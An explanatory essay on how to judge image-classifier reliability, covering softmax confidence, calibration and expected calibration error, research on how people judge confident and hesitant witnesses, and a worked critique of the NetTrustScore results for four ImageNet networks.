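# Confident Errors and Hesitant Correct Answers: Judging the Reliability of Image Classifiers

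## Confidence, correctness and calibration

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "airplane", "cat" or "coffee mug". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Developers set the adjustable numbers in those steps by training the network on pictures that are already labeled. For each new picture, the classifier outputs a label and a number between 0 and 1, called its confidence. Users need to know how often the label is right and how far they can rely on the confidence.

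Researchers test a classifier on a test set, a collection of labelled pictures that were not used to train it. The collection they use most is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 pictures for training and 50,000 for validation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that published results rest on the validation pictures because the organisers never released the labels of the official test pictures. Two smaller collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, hold pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 and 100 classes. Two kinds of answer in a test look like problems, namely wrong answers with high confidence (confident errors) and right answers with low confidence (hesitant correct answers). Whether a confident error should count more heavily against a classifier depends on what each kind of answer reveals.

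### From a picture to a confidence

The last layer of the network produces one score for each class, which practitioners call a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1. The class with the largest $p_k$ becomes the label, and that $p_k$ is usually the confidence.

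Suppose only three classes matter for a picture, with logits of 2.0 for "desk", 1.6 for "monitor" and 0.9 for "coffee mug". Softmax gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, so the label is "desk" and the confidence is 0.50. Doubling all three logits leaves the label unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.64. Nothing in the formula links either confidence to how often such answers are right. Any link comes from training, which usually minimises the average of $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, that average is lowest when the probabilities are the true ones. But real training sets are finite, and Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a network's confidences can fit the training pictures and still be poorly calibrated on new ones.

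### Four kinds of answer

Crossing the verdict with the confidence gives four cases. The confidences in the examples that follow are invented.

A confident, correct prediction is the easy case. For example, a sharp CIFAR-10 photograph shows an airplane, everyone who inspected it chose that label, and the classifier predicts "airplane" with 0.98 confidence.

Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce an ImageNet picture of a cluttered desk for which a correct answer could reasonably be hesitant. The official label is "desk", but the picture also shows a monitor and a coffee mug, which are ImageNet classes too. A classifier that predicts "desk" with 0.50 confidence is correct. Much higher confidence would be hard to justify, since the annotator had to pick one class and could reasonably have picked another.

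A classifier might give a hesitant wrong answer for a photograph of a ship that lost most of its detail when shrunk to a CIFAR thumbnail. It labels the image "airplane" with a confidence of 0.45. The label is wrong, but the low confidence gives the user a reason to doubt it.

A confident error comes with no such warning. Suppose that nearly every car in the training pictures stood on a highway. The network may then have learned to recognise the road. Mucsányi and colleagues call this a spurious cue, meaning a feature that occurs with the label in the data but has nothing to do with it. The classifier then labels a horse on a highway "car" with a confidence of 0.97. If a clinic sent only low-confidence pictures to a physician, an error of this kind would go unreviewed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) singles out this danger.

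No natural threshold separates "confident" from "hesitant" predictions. The range of possible confidence values also depends on the number of classes, because the largest of $K$ probabilities can never be smaller than $1/K$. A confidence of 0.5 is the minimum with two classes, but with a thousand classes it may be far higher than the probability of any other class.

### Calibration and how to measure it

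A confidence of 0.8 ought to mean something one can check. The usual reading, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, adopt, is that out of 100 answers at 0.8, 80 should be right. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if this holds at every level:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the label that the classifier gives, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to weather forecasting, before machine learning. It also notes that the condition is fairly narrow, since it concerns only the top label. A stricter version covers the other labels too. Of all pictures to which a classifier assigns the class "monitor" with probability 0.3, 30% should be monitors, whether or not "monitor" was the top label.

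In practice, hardly any two answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers can't measure the share of right answers at exactly 0.8. Instead, they sort the answers into bins, such as everything above 0.7 and up to 0.8, and compute the share of right answers and the average confidence in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against confidence. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the answers in that bin are right less often than their confidence implies, and a point above it means that they are right more often. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few pictures. A histogram of the confidences beside the diagram shows these counts. Guo and colleagues paired the two in the first figure of their paper. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend the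 pairing and note that most later papers dropped it.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}$ is the share of right answers in a bin and $\text{conf}$ the average confidence there. Suppose a classifier gives 500 answers at 0.6, of which 260 are right, and 500 at 0.9, of which 440 are right. The gaps are $|0.52 - 0.60| = 0.08$ and $|0.88 - 0.90| = 0.02$. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05.

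ECE is convenient but has weaknesses. It depends on the bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 with equal numbers of answers in each, and figures from different schemes are not strictly comparable. ECE also takes the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy, which hides whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident. *V-ECE* (2026), which proposes a better estimator, therefore reports the two separately. More seriously, a classifier can reach an ECE of zero without any useful information in its confidences. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, a classifier that gets 75% of its answers right assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives the blurred ship and the sharp airplane the same confidence. Calibration is thus necessary, but far from sufficient, for confidences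 to be accurate for each picture. It also does not establish whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cautions.

### Two meanings of "overconfident"

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. People use the word "overconfident" for a failure of calibration, but they also often use it for a single wrong answer that had a high confidence score.

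In *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020) apply the term "overconfidence" to individual answers. They call an actor overconfident when it gives a wrong answer with great confidence, and "overcautious" when it gives a right answer hesitantly. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a thesis, still uses the term in this way, describing overconfidence as the tendency of networks to produce highly confident predictions even when they are incorrect.

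Work on calibration mostly uses "overconfident" to describe a group of predictions. Minderer and colleagues call a model overconfident if its predictions are "on average too certain". *Persuasive Calibration* (2025), a theoretical paper, calls a stated probability $p$ over-confident when it exceeds the true average outcome over all the cases that receive $p$. This definition does not apply to a single wrong answer, because one answer has no frequency to compare with $p$.

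Authors switch between the two senses, sometimes within a page. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) defines good calibration by the group standard, then describes systematic overconfidence as a state in which "models assign excessive confidence to incorrect predictions". Read literally, that description covers every classifier that ever makes a confident mistake, including calibrated ones.

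From here on, a classifier is overconfident on a group of answers if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. A single wrong answer given with 0.97 confidence is a confident error, however well calibrated the classifier is.

### Confident errors from a calibrated classifier

The distinction matters because even a calibrated classifier will make confident errors. If it gives 1,000 answers at 0.95 confidence, about 50 will be wrong, and if none were, it would be underconfident at that level. Finding one confident error therefore reveals almost nothing about calibration. If errors are independent, even 20 answers at 0.95 have a 64% chance of including at least one. Detecting miscalibration requires counting the errors across many answers. Among 100 answers at 0.95, a calibrated classifier should make about 5 errors, give or take 2 or so, and 12 would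 be good grounds for suspicion.

Calibration does not make the errors harmless. The 50 wrong answers may be scattered over all sorts of pictures, or they may all be for pictures of horses on highways. The ECE is the same in both cases, but in the second the classifier has a systematic fault that someone could find and repair. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrated every classifier before searching for confident errors, so that the errors it found would not be a by-product of poor calibration.

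It is tempting to move from the single error to the average and to argue that a classifier whose errors have a high mean confidence must be overconfident. That does not follow either. Let a perfectly calibrated classifier give half its answers at 0.6 and half at 0.9. Out of 1,000 answers, 500 have a confidence of 0.6, and 300 of those are right. Of the 500 at 0.9, 450 are right. Accuracy is therefore $750/1000 = 0.75$. Mean confidence on the right answers is

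$$\frac{300 \times 0.6 + 450 \times 0.9}{750} = 0.78$$

and on the wrong ones

$$\frac{200 \times 0.6 + 50 \times 0.9}{250} = 0.66$$

So the errors have an average confidence of 0.66, which is consistent with perfect calibration even though it sounds high for wrong answers. The classifier from the ECE example above also gives half its answers at 0.6 confidence and half at 0.9, but it is right less often.

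| | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong at 0.6 | 300 and 200 | 260 and 240 |
| Right and wrong at 0.9 | 450 and 50 | 440 and 60 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence, all answers | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean confidence, right answers | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mean confidence, wrong answers | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |

Both classifiers have an average confidence of 0.66 on their errors, but one is overconfident because its average confidence across all its predictions, 0.75, is higher than its accuracy, 0.70.

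A test for overconfidence must group answers without regard to whether they are right. Wrong answers taken alone have an accuracy of zero, so any confidence above zero looks like overconfidence. Every classifier would likewise look underconfident on its right answers, where accuracy is 1, unless its confidence in them was also 1. If a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidences have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its average confidence is $\mu + \sigma^2/\mu$ on right answers and $\mu - \sigma^2/(1-\mu)$ on wrong ones. A calibrated classifier that assigned 0.95 to every picture would have zero variance, so its average confidence on errors would also be 0.95.

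Errors that are fairly hesitant on average do not show that a classifier is calibrated, either. Wong and colleagues ran ResNet-50, a widely used network, on 2,500 ImageNet pictures. It was right on 75.6% of them, with a mean confidence of 0.887 on right answers and 0.565 on wrong ones. The calibrated classifier had almost the same accuracy but a higher mean confidence on wrong answers, 0.66. Weighting ResNet-50's two means by its shares of right and wrong answers gives an overall confidence of 0.81, about five points above its accuracy, so it was still overconfident on those pictures.

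### The networks of 2017

Much of the worry about overconfidence dates from the paper by Guo and colleagues. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared the older, five-layer LeNet with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%, against LeNet's 4.85%. On ImageNet, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 5.48%, and most combinations of network and dataset in the study had ECEs between 4% and 10%. The clear exception among the image datasets was a set of house-number photographs, with an ECE of 0.44%, but fewer than 2% of the answers were wrong, which left little room for confidence to exceed accuracy.

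Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from the training objective. Once a large network labels nearly every training picture correctly, it can lower $-\log p_y$ further only by raising its confidence, and its accuracy on new pictures does not always justify the increase. During part of one training run on CIFAR-100, the network's probabilities on test pictures got worse, as measured by $-\log p_y$, while its error fell from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large parameters that restrains the fit), though Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality.

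This finding has held up reasonably well for the networks of its day, but it does not apply to all neural networks. Mucsányi and colleagues caution against generalising from the LeNet comparison, since ResNet-50 networks usually do well on calibration benchmarks and training practice has improved since then. Minderer and colleagues found that several designs from 2020 and 2021 were both accurate and well calibrated, and Hekler and colleagues found that later ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

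## How people judge confident errors and hesitant correct answers

Calibration describes many answers, but a person using a classifier sees its answers one at a time and soon forms an opinion of it. Wong and colleagues designed their 2020 trust score around such opinions. They imagined an oracle, a judge who knows all the right answers, and asked how much it would trust an actor based on the actor's answers. They assumed that trust falls as the actor becomes more confident in a wrong answer or more hesitant about a right one. Their score for a single answer therefore rises with confidence if the answer is right and falls with confidence if it is wrong.

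"Confident Errors and Hesitant Correct Answers" supports its assumptions about how people judge these two kinds of answer by citing three papers by the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and co-authors, from 2007, 2008 and 2019. The experiments support the assumption about confident errors fairly well, with one large exception, but provide much less evidence about hesitant correct answers.

### Witnesses who make a mistake

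Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, studied how a mistake changes people's opinion of a courtroom witness. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the first experiment, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The witness was either certain of his testimony or admitted that he was not. In half the versions, he also mistakenly said the thief had left the room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

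Readers found the confident witness more credible when the transcript contained no mistake, but the uncertain witness more credible when it did. A prosecution witness who made the mistake but had admitted his doubts was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none. Only about a dozen of the 48 readers saw each of the four versions, so the experiment can show the direction of the effect but not much about its size.

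Lebensfeld's (2022) master's thesis, *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, describes the second experiment, in which 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Both witnesses were sure about the accident and the weather, but one was equally sure about what they had done earlier that day and the other only moderately sure. Participants rated both witnesses, then learned that each had been right about the weather and wrong about what they had done earlier, and rated them again.

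Before the correction, participants found the more confident witness more credible. The two summaries disagree about the ratings afterwards. Lebensfeld reports that participants found the witnesses about equally credible, while Jarrett reports that they found the less confident one more credible. In both accounts, the same mistake reduced the confident witness's credibility more than the other's.

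That result leaves open whether participants cared about misplaced confidence or had begun to discount the more confident speaker. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney tested this in *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know (and What You Don't)* (2008). They added conditions in which the less confident witness was wrong about a detail he was sure of and right about the one he doubted. According to Lebensfeld, participants again preferred a witness who had doubted the detail he got wrong to one who was confident throughout. MacCoun and colleagues conclude that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explains credibility, and that people look for a match between the two.

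In their other experiment, the witness misidentified a passenger in the car, and participants rated the confident witness lower for it. They then learned that the person the witness had identified had an identical twin, who had probably been the one in the car. Ratings of the witness's credibility, likeability and honesty returned to their levels before the mistake was revealed. So participants objected to unjustified confidence, and the error mattered only as a sign of it. A score based only on confidence and correctness doesn't reflect whether an error was excusable. At the same confidence, a classifier gets the same score for confusing two nearly identical birds as for calling a horse a car.

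Adults do not always compare a speaker's confidence with her accuracy. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney et al., 2011) tested adults and children aged five and six. Both groups used confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe, but only the adults trusted a speaker less when her confidence did not match her accuracy. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a later study of preschoolers, notes that when those adults had to do a second task at the same time, they relied, like the children, on the witness who had been confident about everything. A physician who checks a classifier's output between other duties may be in a similar position.

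### Stated confidence and a confident manner

Other research seemed to contradict the courtroom results. In three studies from 2013, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found that people who acted confident in a group did not lose status when the group saw how poorly they had done. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, suspected that the results differed because of how people expressed their confidence. The courtroom witnesses had stated it in words, whereas the people in the 2013 studies had mostly shown it through posture and tone of voice.

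In their first experiment, 444 people recruited online guessed emotions from photographs of faces. They then chose between a confident and a cautious partner for a second round, in which a higher joint score improved their chances of winning $50. Half the participants read statements from the two candidates about the practice round. The confident candidate wrote that he had done better than the vast majority, and the cautious one that he had probably scored below average. The other half instead watched videos of about 30 seconds in which the candidates gave only background information, such as where they were from. The confident candidate stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly.

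Participants rated both candidates from 1 to 6, learned that both had scored below average in the practice round, and rated them again.

| How candidates expressed confidence | Confident, before | Cautious, before | Confident, after | Cautious, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 4.39 | 3.19 | 2.80 | 3.19 |
| Manner only | 4.12 | 3.07 | 2.82 | 2.45 |

Before the scores came out, just over two thirds of participants chose the confident candidate, whether they had read statements or watched videos. Afterwards, 60% of those who had read the statements chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one.

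Participants did penalize the man in the video. His rating fell by 1.30 points, not much less than the 1.59 points lost by the man with the written boast. The cautious candidates differed more. The rating of the one who had written, correctly, that he probably scored below average did not change, while the one who had merely looked timid lost 0.62 points. Much of the reversal therefore came from credit that participants gave for an accurate self-assessment, which the candidate with the slumped posture did not receive.

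Tenney and colleagues found the same pattern with 201 people who guessed ages instead of emotions, with 311 people who judged women, and with 256 students, half of whom met the candidates in person. In the experiment with women, the confident candidate's rating fell by nearly the same amount in both conditions, which again suggests that the difference came mainly from the cautious candidate.

Tenney and colleagues attribute the results to what they call plausible deniability. A test score can refute a candidate's boast about the test, but a candidate who only spoke loudly can later say that he never expected to do well, because a loud voice is not a specific claim. In a further experiment with 462 people, both candidates said this after the scores came out. Participants rated the denial and the candidate's trustworthiness together at 3.63 out of 6 if he had only acted confident and at 2.33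 if he had put his confidence in writing.

In the strongest test of this explanation, all participants watched the same videos of two men tapping at a tablet, one briskly with nods, the other slowly with hesitations. Some participants believed the men were doing the emotion test, and others believed they were rating products online. Both groups then learned that the men had done poorly on the emotion test. Participants who thought they had watched the product ratings still preferred the brisk man, by 63% to 37%. Those who thought they had watched the emotion test split almost evenly, with 53% preferring the hesitant man. A confident manner therefore lost its advantage when people could connect it with a specific failure.

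In a final experiment, 302 students judged two business advisors, each of whom had made one good decision and one bad one. When the advisors' confidence was stated in writing next to the video, students rated the cautious advisor higher, at 3.49 against 3.14. With neither sound nor writing, they rated the two equally. The students who heard no sound had also judged the confident advisor to be a little less sure of his decisions, which seems to explain part of the difference.

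A classifier's confidence is most like the written statement, because it is a number attached to one answer, and the true label can show that the answer was wrong. The exception for a confident manner therefore does not apply to a classifier that displays 0.97 next to a wrong label. It might apply to an app that displays only the label, in clear type and with no sign of doubt. But this is an extrapolation, because the participants in these experiments judged only people, and people may be more or less forgiving of software than of a witness.

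### The weaker evidence on hesitant correct answers

Wong and colleagues write that participants in the 2019 experiments evaluated cautious people less positively than confident ones, which is true of the ratings participants gave before they knew the scores. After learning the scores, they still rated the confident candidate higher only when the candidates had shown their confidence through manner alone and nothing tied that manner to the test. When the candidates had stated their confidence in words, which is the case closest to a classifier's, participants rated the cautious one higher.

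In most of the experiments, the cautious candidates doubted themselves and then did poorly, so they were closer to a classifier that is wrong at 0.45 confidence than to one that is hesitant but correct. In the experiment with students who could meet the candidates, both candidates had scored about average. The man who had written that he was probably below average had therefore been somewhat too modest, and his rating rose from 3.81 to 4.13.

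In the 2007 transcript without a mistake, readers rated an uncertain witness below a confident one, though neither had been caught in an error. This is closer to the case of a hesitant correct answer, but nobody told the readers that the testimony was correct. MacCoun and colleagues suggest that people treat confidence as a sign of being right when they have nothing else to go on, which would be enough to explain the preference. The trust score's assumption is about an oracle that already knows the answer and doesn't need such signs.

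One witness in the 2008 experiment was right about the detail he doubted, but he was also wrong about a detail he was sure of, so his ratings would reflect both. Tenney and colleagues mention earlier research in which people whose confidence was justified gained status and seemed more competent. A person who knows the answer is "cat" will probably think somewhat better of a classifier that outputs "cat" with 0.95 confidence than of one that outputs it with 0.50. The three papers don't establish how large this effect is, or whether it is comparable to the effect of a confident error.

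### Being trusted and being reliable

Even if people reacted exactly as Wong and colleagues assume, a classifier with a higher trust score would not necessarily be more reliable. In the 2019 experiments, the experimenters always gave both candidates equally good results. Participants still trusted one more than the other, and which one depended on whether he had written a sentence or stretched out his arms. The two groups who watched the men with the tablet saw identical behaviour and read identical results, but reached different verdicts because they held different beliefs about what the men were doing.

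In a series of eyewitness studies that Lebensfeld describes, she and Laura Smalarz told participants that a witness had seen the crime under poor conditions, such as bad light or a long distance. Participants then lost more trust in highly confident witnesses than in moderately confident ones, and ended up believing both about equally. Yet some researchers, including Semmler and colleagues in 2018, argue that highly confident witnesses are very likely to be right even under such conditions, if the police conduct the line-up properly. If so, participants were wrong to trust highly confident witnesses no more than moderately confident ones. Expert testimony that highly confident witnesses can be reliable even under poor conditions weakened the effect but did not remove it.

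A defender of the trust score could answer that participants were judging something real. Someone who hears a confident mistake learns that the speaker's certainty may be worth less than it seemed, and this matters for everything else the speaker says. The answer is a good one, and simple arithmetic supports it. Take a speaker who claims 0.95 confidence and may be either calibrated or right only 80% of the time. A mistake has a probability of 0.05 in one case and 0.20 in the other, so a single mistake multiplies the odds that the speaker is overconfident by

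$$\frac{0.20}{0.05} = 4$$

A hesitant correct answer is much weaker evidence. Take a speaker who claims 0.60 and may be either calibrated or right 75% of the time, which is the same gap of 15 points in the other direction. One correct answer multiplies the odds of underconfidence by only

$$\frac{0.75}{0.60} = 1.25$$

A listener who has heard only a few statements is therefore justified in reacting more strongly to a confident error than to a hesitant correct answer. But the reason for this weakens as the evidence grows, so the same rule may not suit a test set. A juror might be able to check one or two of a witness's statements, while a developer can check thousands of a classifier's answers. Over 1,000 answers given with 0.95 confidence, a calibrated classifier makes about 50 errors and one that is right 80% of the time makes about 200, a difference the developer can easily detect.

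### Reliance as part of performance

Even so, we can't disregard trust entirely. Most important classifiers give their answers to a person, and a correct answer doesn't help if that person ignores it. In a clinic, the goal is for more patients to receive the right diagnosis, which depends on how much the physician relies on the software as well as on how accurate it is.

Sieck and Arkes, two psychologists at Ohio State University, asked participants to judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. In all three experiments they seldom looked at it, performed worse than it did, and were highly overconfident in their own judgement. Neither telling them how their answers had turned out nor giving them ordinary feedback on their calibration corrected the overconfidence.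 A more intensive form of calibration feedback, used in the last experiment, did reduce it, and participants then relied on the equation more and made better judgements. The experiments concern people's use of a helpful tool, not their reaction to the confidence it states, but they show that people's results with a tool can improve without any change to the tool.

Stated confidence can affect reliance in the same way. The calibrated classifier from the previous section was right on 300 of the 500 answers it gave with 0.6 confidence and 450 of the 500 it gave with 0.9. If a user accepts every answer at 0.9, decides alone whenever the confidence is 0.6, and labels 70% of those pictures correctly, the pair gets $350 + 450 = 800$ pictures right, compared with 750 for the classifier alone. The user ignores 300 correct answers, but this is sensible because 200 wrong answers came with the same confidence.

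If the classifier improved so that 400 of the 500 hesitant answers were right, but its confidence in them stayed at 0.6, it would get 850 pictures right on its own. The user would still see 0.6 and override it, so the pair would stay at 800. Because of the underconfidence, the pair would get 50 fewer pictures right than the classifier alone. Overconfidence can do similar damage. If only 300 of the 500 answers at 0.9 were right, the user would still accept them all, and would get 50 fewer right than by deciding alone at the same 70% accuracy.

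In each of these cases, the harm comes from a mismatch between confidence and accuracy across a whole group of answers. A hesitant correct answer leads users to ignore good advice on that occasion, but routinely overriding hesitant answers does harm only if the user is less accurate on them than the classifier. The test set can't be used to check this because it contains no information about users.

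So developers who want to know how users will rely on a classifier have to observe people using it with the display it will have in practice. The trust score can't replace such a trial, because it describes the reaction of an oracle that sees the true label, which users usually don't see when they have to decide. They are in the same position as the participants before the test scores came out, about two thirds of whom chose the confident candidate. At that point, confident errors are the wrong answers users are most likely to accept, so a forecast of their trust would have to give these errors a high value, but the trust score gives them a low one.

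## The trust score and what it found on ImageNet

Wong and two colleagues published their trust score in September 2020 because they thought existing measures fell short. Most estimated how uncertain a network was about a single picture, without considering whether its answer was right. Another compared the network's answer with the labels of the most similar training pictures, which takes a lot of computing. As far as they knew, none gave one figure for a whole network. They wanted a figure that developers could compute quickly from any labelled test set and explain to a user.

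### A score for one answer

Wong and colleagues turned their two assumptions, about confident errors and hesitant correct answers, into a formula that they call question-answer trust:

$$Q = \begin{cases} C^{\alpha} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (1-C)^{\beta} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that the developer chooses. With both set to 1, the score for a correct answer is its confidence, and the score for a wrong answer is 1 minus its confidence. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

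The four invented pictures from the first section illustrate how this works. The sharp airplane, correctly labelled with 0.98 confidence, scores 0.98. The cluttered desk, correctly labelled at 0.50, scores 0.50. The blurred ship that the classifier called an airplane at 0.45 scores 0.55, and the horse on the highway that it called a car at 0.97 scores 0.03. A wrong answer can therefore score higher than a right one, as the ship scores slightly higher than the desk.

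Raising $\beta$ lowers the score of every wrong answer. With $\beta = 2$, the ship's score drops from 0.55 to 0.30 and the horse's from 0.03 to almost zero. Wong and colleagues suggest a higher $\beta$ for uses such as clinical decision support, but kept both exponents at 1 in their own tests.

The formula uses only the confidence in the chosen label, not how the network divided the remaining probability. Suppose a network labels a horse "car" with 0.60 confidence. It may have given "horse" a probability of 0.39, so that it nearly got the answer right, or a probability of 0.01. The score is 0.40 either way. This problem disappears with only two classes, because the right label gets whatever probability the wrong one doesn't. With both exponents at 1, question-answer trust is then the probability that the network gave to the true class.

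### From one answer to a whole network

A test produces thousands of these scores, and Wong and colleagues summarise them at three levels. The most detailed is the trust density, which shows how the scores for one class are distributed. They draw it as a smooth curve by replacing each score with a bell-shaped bump and adding the bumps together. Each bump has width $0.5/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pictures, or about 0.07 for 50 pictures, so the curve blurs any finer detail.

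The average score for a class is its trust coefficient, and the coefficients for all the classes make up the trust spectrum. An average can hide large differences. On "hammer", two of the tested networks had almost identical coefficients but very different densities. One had many scores near 0 and many near 1 because it was often confidently wrong and often confidently right. The other's scores were mostly in the middle range because its answers were hesitant.

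At the top level is the NetTrustScore, the average of the class coefficients weighted by how often each class occurs. On a test set, this is the same as the average score over all $n$ answers. When both exponents are 1, it depends on just three numbers, namely the accuracy $a$, the mean confidence on right answers $\bar{c}_{\text{right}}$ and the mean confidence on wrong ones $\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}$:

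$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i = a\,\bar{c}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,(1-\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}})$$

Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models*, give every class the same weight instead of weighting classes by frequency. The choice makes no difference if all classes have the same number of test pictures, but it can matter a lot in medicine. Suppose a clinic tests a classifier on 900 healthy patients, with an average trust of 0.95, and 100 sick ones, with an average of 0.40. Weighting by frequency gives 0.895, while equal weights give 0.675. A published NetTrustScore for unbalanced data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

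The meaning of "one class" is similarly ambiguous. Wong and colleagues describe a trust density as covering all pictures that the network answers with a given label, which suggests grouping by the network's answer, but their symbol for the class stands for the true label. The horse that the network called a car lowers the trust for "car" under the first reading and for "horse" under the second. Their follow-up paper groups by the true label in its main example, so they probably meant that throughout.

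That follow-up paper, *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020), adds two tools. One is the trust matrix, which has a cell for every combination of a true label and a label given by the network. Each cell contains the average question-answer trust for that combination, with right answers on the diagonal. Off the diagonal, a low number means the network confuses those two classes confidently, and a high number means it confuses them hesitantly. An ordinary confusion matrix shows how often each mistake happens but not how confident the network was.

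The other tool splits a trust density into two curves, called conditional trust densities, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. This separates hesitant right answers from hesitant wrong ones, which can both score 0.5 and are indistinguishable on the combined curve.

### Four networks on 2,500 pictures

Wong and colleagues tested the score on four widely used networks, using 2,500 ImageNet photographs. MobileNet-V1, MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 are small networks designed to need little computation, with between 1.3 and 3.3 million adjustable numbers, while ResNet-50 has nearly 24 million. The first four columns of figures below are theirs. The last two, overall confidence and its excess over accuracy, use the same calculation as for ResNet-50 in the first section.

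| Network | NetTrustScore | Accuracy | Mean confidence, right answers | Mean confidence, wrong answers | Mean confidence, all answers | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 0.713 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.724 | 7.9 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 0.723 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.725 | 6.4 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.739 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.735 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.776 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.808 | 5.2 |

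ResNet-50's NetTrustScore can be rebuilt from its row. Its right answers score 0.887 on average, and its wrong ones score $1 - 0.565 = 0.435$, so

$$0.756 \times 0.887 + 0.244 \times 0.435 = 0.671 + 0.106 = 0.777$$

which agrees with the published 0.776 apart from rounding. Right answers contribute most of the total, and the networks come out in the same order by NetTrustScore as by accuracy.

The scores are closer together than the accuracies, however. ResNet-50 beats MobileNet-V2 by 6.9 points in accuracy but by only 3.7 points in NetTrustScore. Wong and colleagues attribute the small lead to ResNet-50's greater confidence in its wrong answers. They argue that small networks are nearly as trustworthy as large ones, even though they make many more mistakes.

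The arithmetic doesn't really support that explanation. Take MobileNet-V2, leave both of its mean confidences as they are and raise only its accuracy to ResNet-50's 75.6%. Its NetTrustScore becomes

$$0.756 \times 0.845 + 0.244 \times 0.507 = 0.763$$

The gain is 2.3 points with the confidences unchanged. A wrong answer from MobileNet-V2 already scores 0.507 on average and a right one 0.845, so converting an error into a right answer adds only about 0.34 to the score for that image. Giving the imaginary network ResNet-50's higher confidence on right answers adds another 3.2 points, and giving it ResNet-50's higher confidence on wrong answers subtracts 1.8. Together, these higher confidences increase ResNet-50's lead from 2.3 points to 3.7. The lead looks small mainly because the formula gives substantial credit for errors made at around 0.5 confidence.

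This also weakens the case for the small networks. MobileNet-V1 misclassified more than a third of the pictures, and those wrong answers still scored 0.485 on average. Whether users would find it nearly as trustworthy as ResNet-50 depends on whether anyone acts on its low confidence. If an app displays only the label, users see all of those errors.

### Why the best network was the most confident when wrong

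ResNet-50 made the fewest errors but gave them the highest average confidence, 0.565, compared with 0.493 for MobileNet-V2. Wong and colleagues call this overconfidence and praise MobileNet-V2 for being less confident when it is wrong. They don't explain what causes the difference.

A likely explanation is that ResNet-50 was more confident overall. Its mean confidence across all answers was 7.4 points higher than MobileNet-V2's, which was largely justified because its accuracy was 6.9 points higher. A network can't identify which of its answers are wrong, so when its overall confidence rises, its confidence in the wrong answers tends to rise too.

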